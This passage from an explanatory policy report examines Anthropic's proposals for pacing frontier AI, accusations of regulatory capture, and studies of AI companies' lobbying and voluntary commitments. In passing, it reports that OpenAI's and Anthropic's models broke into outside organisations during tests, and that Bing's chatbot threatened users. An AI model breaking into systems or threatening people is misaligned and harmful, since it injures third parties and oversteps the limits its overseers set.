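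- After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The outline reverses the draft on most of the disputed points.

| Subject | Leaked draft (October) | Amodei's outline (November) |
| --- | --- | --- |
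| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company |
| Stopping a model | Commerce Department must convince a court of an imminent risk | Government can block release or training |
| Using a new model to build the next | Some provisions on automated research | Wait of 60 to 90 days |
| State laws | Overridden on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | States free to go further "in most areas" |
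| Liability for harm | State common law kept | Existing liability kept |

Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points.

But the outline states principles and has no legislative text yet. In June, Amodei had also proposed letting the government block dangerous models, and when his staff turned that idea into a bill, they added a role for a court, a high threshold and a list of permitted reasons for blocking a model. A bill based on the outline could narrow "near the frontier" and "significantly more capable" in the same way.

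California legislators have already written a similar waiting period into a bill, so Anthropic could now endorse a specific version of its own idea. SB 27, introduced on 8 December, would bar the largest developers from using a new model to automate AI research for a set period, though they could still sell it or use it for safety work. It would also cap the share of computing power they use for research, which Amodei did not propose. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year.

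### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own. If a developer finishes a much stronger model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves each model 106 days, or 88% of the time, to help build its successor. A 60-day wait leaves 50% of the time, and a 90-day wait leaves 25%. Older models can keep working during the wait, so research would slow down but not stop.

Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November until at least January, moved more than 100 staff to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) and said he might extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week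 delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But he described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

A fair explanation for the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is that a longer wait hurts a company less if its rivals must wait too. The gap also means that Anthropic has not yet accepted the longer wait it wants the law to require.

### Agreement on slowing down

Employees of AI companies proposed pacing before Amodei did. On 28 July, four months before he listed his five principles, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request is more credible because they knew the technology well and many presumably had shares or jobs that a slowdown could hurt. They signed as individuals, though, and did not speak for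 their companies.

Amodei took up their phrase in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The rival laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Huang had commercial reasons to object, because Amodei also wanted to keep export controls on chips.

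News outlets described the reaction to the November outline differently. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". A day later, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) relayed an Axios report that leaders of the biggest companies were asking for rules on advanced AI. Both reports can be true, because a chief executive can want limits without wanting the ones Anthropic proposed. For example, OpenAI's leaders said laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, which is close to Amodei's fifth principle but does not include a 60-day wait.

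### Who would pay

David Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, an accusation he had also made in 2025 over Anthropic's support for state laws. In September, he had urged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily without asking for anything in return. He thought product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". Amodei responds that both liability and regulation are necessary.

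Congress has not enacted either of Anthropic's proposals, so they could at most be attempts at regulatory capture. The table shows who would probably bear the cost of each November principle.

| Principle | Who would pay most | Would Anthropic gain on rivals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessments | Frontier developers that do few now | Slightly, because it already publishes some |
| Testing with power to block | Developers whose models fail | Only if its own models pass more often |
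| Evaluators inside the company | Developers without them | A little, though OpenAI has promised them too |
| Wait before using a new model | Whoever has the strongest new model | Probably not while it leads, if followers are exempt |
| Limits on capability without matching safety | Developers with weak safeguards | Probably |

Small companies far from the frontier would be exempt, so the plan would not overburden start-ups, but a company that caught up with the leaders would take on all five duties at once. The last principle could also burden developers of open-weight models, because users can remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

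Amodei has not defined which models would trigger the wait, and its effect depends on that definition. American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If only a model that beats every existing one triggers the wait, a leader with a three-month advantage could lose much of it while its rivals catch up. If every developer has to wait on reaching the same level, the leader waits first and its rivals wait later, so the order stays the same. Anthropic's voluntary rule applies to models that "advance the frontier", which suggests the first definition.

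The suspicion of capture is harder to dismiss for the second step of the September plan, in which companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some such agreements are "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, because this can protect their profits. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage may be necessary to get rivals to agree, but it also benefits the companies already in front.

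The leaked October draft would have helped the industry in another way. Its limits on government power would have protected OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so it would have done little to raise rivals' costs. If the critics are right that it would have made dangerous models harder to stop, the public would have borne the risk, and the draft fits the definition of capture better than the plan Sacks attacked.

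### The share sale

Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after it filed confidentially to go public. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the man calling for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing a share sale.

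The shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. Amodei published his outline 11 days later, so he can't have written it to raise the offer price, although existing shareholders could still benefit. The September essay came before the sale, but it gave investors a reason to worry because it called for slower growth in the capabilities they were paying for.

When Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose about 8% in early trading. The Associated Press had reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day, when the share price was about $97, so the rise added around $130 billion. This suggests investors didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much, which weakens the claim that it was a costly sacrifice. But one morning's rise is weak evidence, because the price had already swung from 17% above the offer price to below it within about a week.

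### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

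Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company that adopts a good practice attracts staff and customers, and its rivals then copy the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead and that staying there speeds up the whole field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff. He considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that the strategy makes other companies race towards superintelligence too, and that Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate.

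The statement's signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They agreed on a sentence about Anthropic, but many would want opposite changes to the company's proposals. Sacks and Calvin disagree in the same way, since Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation and Calvin thought its draft contained too little.

Criticism from both sides doesn't show that a proposal is about right. If some critics want a maximum fine of zero and others want $1 billion, both groups will object to a maximum of $1 and to one of $999 million. Opposing critics can also both be right, since strict licensing could keep new competitors out and still approve a dangerous model.

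Sacks, who advises the president on AI, rejected Anthropic's plan, and the company's usual allies forced it to revise its draft. This opposition is evidence against one simple theory of regulatory capture, in which a company and friendly officials write the rules together.

Other critics object mainly to Anthropic being the author. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), Timothy Noah wants the government to regulate AI but not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Improving the clauses would not meet this objection, but Congress could partly meet it by adopting the idea of a waiting period and letting people with no stake in any developer define which companies and models it covers.

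## What studies of many comments, companies and policies have found

A bill such as SB 53 attracts attention because one large developer endorsed it and others did not, so it may not be typical. For a wider view, researchers have analysed thousands of comments, interviewed people who watch companies lobby, and scored 16 companies on the same promises. These studies are better at showing what is common than what changed a policy.

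### What companies cite in their comments

Legal scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control over a rule by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 40 federal dockets on AI, which are the public files for proposed rules or requests for information.

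The researchers collected 13,698 comments but excluded 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, as well as copies from mass campaigns. After these and some smaller exclusions, 2,664 remained. They used a language model to extract the citations and tested its accuracy on 101 comments they had labelled themselves. The table gives their estimates for a comment of average length, with the last column calculated from their ratios.

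| Who wrote the comment | Citations compared with a company's comment | Expected number of citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University | 2.4 times as many | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
| Company | Same | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through comments alone.

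However, the study's comparison holds length constant, and information capture depends partly on volume. In its model, a comment that is 2.7 times as long contains 3.5 times as many citations. A company comment 2.7 times the average length would therefore cite about 14 sources, more than a university does in an average comment. Companies also submitted 709 of the comments in the study, more than any other group. Comparing the total amount of material from each group would better test whether companies swamp officials.

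Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of companies, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write informally and leave the legal arguments to their associations. Similarly, Google and Meta stayed silent on SB 53 while CCIA, which represents them, opposed the bill. Counting only what companies submit under their own names therefore misses some of the arguments made on their behalf.

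More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 commenters made 54.8% of these citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. Of the research that universities cited, 40.3% was their own, compared with 15.6% for companies, so the results don't support the researchers' statement in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. When companies cited their own research, nearly two-thirds of it had not been peer reviewed. That isn't always a fault, since a developer may be the only organisation that has tested its model, but officials then have no independent source to compare the research with.

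The study measures what commenters supplied, not what officials did with it. Many of the dockets never led to a rule, so the researchers had no final text to compare with the comments. One of their statistical models lists 26 dockets instead of 40.

### From comments to final rules

Research on other subjects has followed comments through to the final rule. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later ones, including a 2006 article by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, found that they did. This influence may not reflect favouritism, because respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which large companies can more easily afford to produce.

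Alexander Love's study, which Tran and colleagues also summarise, examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the time that an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court. An agency's citation of a company's comment is therefore poor evidence that the company got what it asked for.

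*When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, seems to show more responsive agencies, which made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made a change more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, but much less often when they wanted a different policy. Comments on a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely led to a change in policy.

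The two results are compatible because one is a share of citations and the other is a share of issues. Suppose commenters raise ten issues and the agency changes the text on four of them, or 40%. If it cites two comments on each of those four issues and three on each of the other six, 18 of its 26 citations, or 69%, are on issues where it changed nothing. Neither result shows how many of the changes the agency would have made without the comments.

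Both may also miss some successes. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests sent huge comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. If a company fails to persuade the agency but wins in court on an argument from its comment, a study of final rules will count the comment as a failure. Holm and Goodwin also point to influence before the formal comment stage. For example, the organisers of the EU code of practice consulted developers before the first draft.

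*Policy Influence*, a chapter on public pressure campaigns, groups organisations into lobbying coalitions and then checks by hand, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it wanted. Researchers could use this method to study AI policy once agencies have written enough binding rules about AI.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Much lobbying happens in private, so some researchers ask people who have seen it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They spoke with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees worked in the United States. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

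| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | An example that came up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions people discuss | 15 | Claims that regulation would cost the United States an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy: direct contact with policymakers | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture: influence on researchers who may then influence policy | 10 | Money for laboratories and professorships |
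| Information management: choosing what to disclose | 9 | OpenAI's publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status: policymakers' respect for fame or expertise | 7 | Politicians who want to be near "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture: influence on journalists | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A promise by Andreessen Horowitz to fund like-minded candidates |
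| Information overload: more material than officials can assess | 1 | Companies' many comments on a federal AI risk framework |

These counts reflect people's perceptions and don't measure how powerful each channel is. Fifteen people may have noticed agenda-setting because it happens in public. The interviewer supplied the list of tactics, so some people may have agreed that a tactic mattered without having thought of it themselves. Wei and colleagues also didn't contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies' own view of their lobbying is missing.

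The ranking is probably out of date as well. One interviewee thought donations were not yet a dominant channel but soon could be, and super PACs on both sides of the AI debate have since spent heavily on elections. Lobbying has grown too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than three years earlier. Lobbyists who reported working on AI only once are counted the same as those who worked on nothing else.

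Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea didn't apply when training a model costs a billion dollars. Ball similarly observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. He thinks schools, lawyers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens might also try to sway a central regulator.

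Interviewees gave several reasons why a company might support a rule. A policy analyst thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect public safety. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits both explanations, and the interviews cannot show which was more important.

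A newer and more critical study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the dominant narratives were that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape". The researchers also found large political donations, retaliation against whistleblowers, and former policymakers who went to work for AI companies. These examples are good evidence that companies use such tactics. To judge how well the tactics work, researchers would also need cases in which companies tried them and lost, as developers did over copyright in Britain and the United States.

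### Safety work as an argument against binding rules

Companies can also set the policy agenda through technical work. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use work on safety and privacy to reduce the effect of regulation, even when the work is useful. They borrow two concepts from a 2003 article on file-sharing networks by the legal scholar Tim Wu. "Avoidance" means designing technology so that an existing law is harder to apply. For example, a company that trains a model on synthetic data (computer-generated records that resemble real ones) can argue that it never collected anyone's personal information. "Change" means influencing future laws. Wu was thinking mainly of lobbying, and Yew and Judge add safety tests, open-source releases and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developer intends).

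Yew and Judge's best example concerns tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI called the science of such tests "nascent" in a 2023 comment and wanted government to help develop it. Commenting on SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic called the same immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies rely on these tests in their own voluntary safety frameworks, in which a worrying result triggers extra safeguards. Yew and Judge describe a feedback loop in which companies present the tests as rigorous enough for self-regulation but too immature for law, so companies and governments fund more research, which then makes self-regulation look more scientific.

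The companies could reply that both claims are true. If ten of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags eight of them along with 18 of the 90 safe ones, only 31% of the flagged models are dangerous. That is good enough for a developer deciding which models to examine further, but a law that banned every flagged model would ban 18 safe ones. This is a good argument against an automatic ban, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to run tests and publish the results, since publication would help others improve the tests.

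Google made a similar argument in 2026, when it objected to the Massachusetts evaluations because there were no agreed standards. Anthropic supported those evaluations, so it evidently no longer thought the science was too young for any such requirement. A company that still thinks so could argue more convincingly by specifying how accurate a test would have to be before it accepted a binding rule.

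Yew and Judge also report that Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act. The final Act exempts open-source systems unless they fall under its rules on high-risk uses, prohibited practices or transparency. Many small developers also benefit from that exemption, and Carpenter's warning against inferring capture from a match between a company's request and the final law applies here.

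The article is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such arguments changed a law. It also explicitly does not assume that safety techniques fail to protect people or that companies describe them misleadingly. It therefore gives officials a reason to examine a company's technical argument closely, but not to assume it is wrong.

### Is missing evidence a reason to wait?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wanted policy based on "empirical evidence and science". Few people would disagree, but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that such demands can prevent governments from getting the evidence. They give several reasons why existing research is likely to understate some risks:

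- Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- Researchers find some harms hard to measure in a laboratory, such as subtle bias in how a model describes different groups of people.
- A disaster that hasn't happened yet leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.
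- Technology companies employ or fund many of the researchers.

They therefore want governments to begin with rules that make AI development more transparent, and they list 15 transparency goals. Governments could then use what they learn to decide whether to impose restrictions.

Casper and colleagues show that calls for more evidence about AI use wording that is hard to tell apart from that of earlier calls about tobacco and climate change. The resemblance is not very informative, because someone who honestly thinks the evidence is weak would use the same words. Tobacco companies deserve blame because their own research had confirmed the harm. Outsiders can find out whether an AI company's research has also confirmed harm only if the company has to disclose what it knows, which supports the argument for transparency rules.

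They also criticise a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, in which 17 researchers wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. The article did not disclose that five of the 17 had ties to for-profit companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies such as World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. In October 2024 the researchers added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were personal. The note did not name the companies, so readers could not judge how each researcher might gain.

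The criticism of the disclosure is fair, but the ties don't show that the argument was wrong or that the researchers wanted no rules. Several of them, including Bommasani, Li and Liang, later worked on the California report, which recommends disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These recommendations are close to what Casper and colleagues want governments to do first.

Some critics raise more basic objections to acting early. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster caused by human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wants regulators to establish what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues, who quote all three, acknowledge that people who call for evidence-based policy often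 disagree with one another. Both objections are stronger against banning a kind of model than against requiring its developer to report accidents, because the reports would supply some of the missing data.

Tran and colleagues think it contradictory that companies call for evidence-based policy but cite less evidence than most other commenters. The criticism would be stronger if the researchers had counted claims that lacked a source, because a company that uses its comment to describe its own experience has less to cite than a university that reviews the literature.

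### What companies did about their White House promises

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, which allow a more direct comparison of what AI companies say with what they do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have people test their models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

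*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67%, and Apple 13%. The average was 53%. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, and only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

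A zero means the researchers found no adequate public document, so a company could keep a promise in private and still score zero. This matters most for security, since describing defences in detail may help thieves. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which they score at zero in the text and 100% in their detailed results.

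Companies that made no models for generating images or audio automatically got all four points for labelling such content. Anthropic was one of them, and its score would fall from 80% to 77% without those four questions.

The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the promises better fit what the first group already did. If so, some companies got public credit for continuing as before, much as Anthropic could with SB 53. The scores don't show that the promises changed anything, because the researchers did not score the same companies before July 2023 or include companies that never signed.

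The scores also don't show much about later behaviour. By May 2026, five companies had testing agreements with CAISI, including the four highest scorers but not Amazon or Meta, which tied for fifth place. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned a point for their earlier agreements with the same office, so this partly counts one fact twice. Those two companies scored highest, yet in July 2026 both disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

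Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises be specific, fit each company's business and come with a public progress report, perhaps after six months. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 partly meets these recommendations, since outside auditors are supposed to check the companies' work. If the auditors' findings stay private, researchers will again have to rely on what the companies publish.

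### Does the endorser's name change public opinion?

None of these studies tested whether people like an AI rule more when they hear that OpenAI, Anthropic or an advocacy group supports it. An ordinary poll can't show this either. The poll Anthropic paid for in Massachusetts, for instance, measured how popular a package of rules was, but not whether knowing who supported it changed people's opinions.

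The closest evidence comes from two studies of other subjects, the survey in which Lupia and McCubbins attributed an opinion on prison spending to a talk-show host and the San Diego exit poll on a renewable energy measure. The exit poll was not an experiment, so voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure may have differed from other voters in other ways that affected their votes.

These results may not hold for AI. Most voters have paid an electricity bill for years and can guess why a utility would oppose a costly requirement, but few know what a frontier developer stands to gain or lose from an independent audit, and the developers themselves disagree about audits. A talk-show host has no obvious financial interest in prison spending, whereas a developer has a large one in AI rules. Californians voted on the energy measure, but legislators and governors decide on AI bills, and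 they usually know more than voters do about what developers want.

An experiment on AI would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly divide participants into four groups and show them all the same summary of the FRONTIER Act's audit rules. One group would hear that a developer supports the rules, another that an advocacy group does, and another that both do, while the fourth would hear nothing about supporters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 55% support, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 6,300 in all. If they divided a sample the size of the Massachusetts survey into four, they could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more.

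A useful addition would be a group that hears that a developer opposes the rules. People who distrust AI companies might take that opposition as a sign that the rules are strong, in which case a company could increase support for a bill by attacking it.

### What each design can establish

| Design | Examples | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting the sources in comments | Tran and colleagues | Who supplies which kinds of evidence | Whether officials used it |
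| Comparing comments with final rules | Love; *When Will They Listen?* | How often a change follows a comment | Whether the agency would have made the change anyway |
| Interviewing experts | Wei and colleagues | Which tactics informed people notice, including private ones | How often the tactics succeed |
| Analysing arguments | Yew and Judge; Casper and colleagues | How a reasonable-sounding argument could weaken or delay a rule | That it did so, or that the speaker was insincere |
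| Scoring public documents | Wang and colleagues | What companies had disclosed by a given date | What they did in private, or whether a promise caused it |
| Varying the endorser at random in a survey | Lupia and McCubbins, on prison spending | Whether the endorser's name changes respondents' opinions | Whether legislators would react in the same way |
| Comparing successive drafts of one text | The EU code of practice; SB 53 | When a provision changed, and who had asked for the change by then | How typical the case is |
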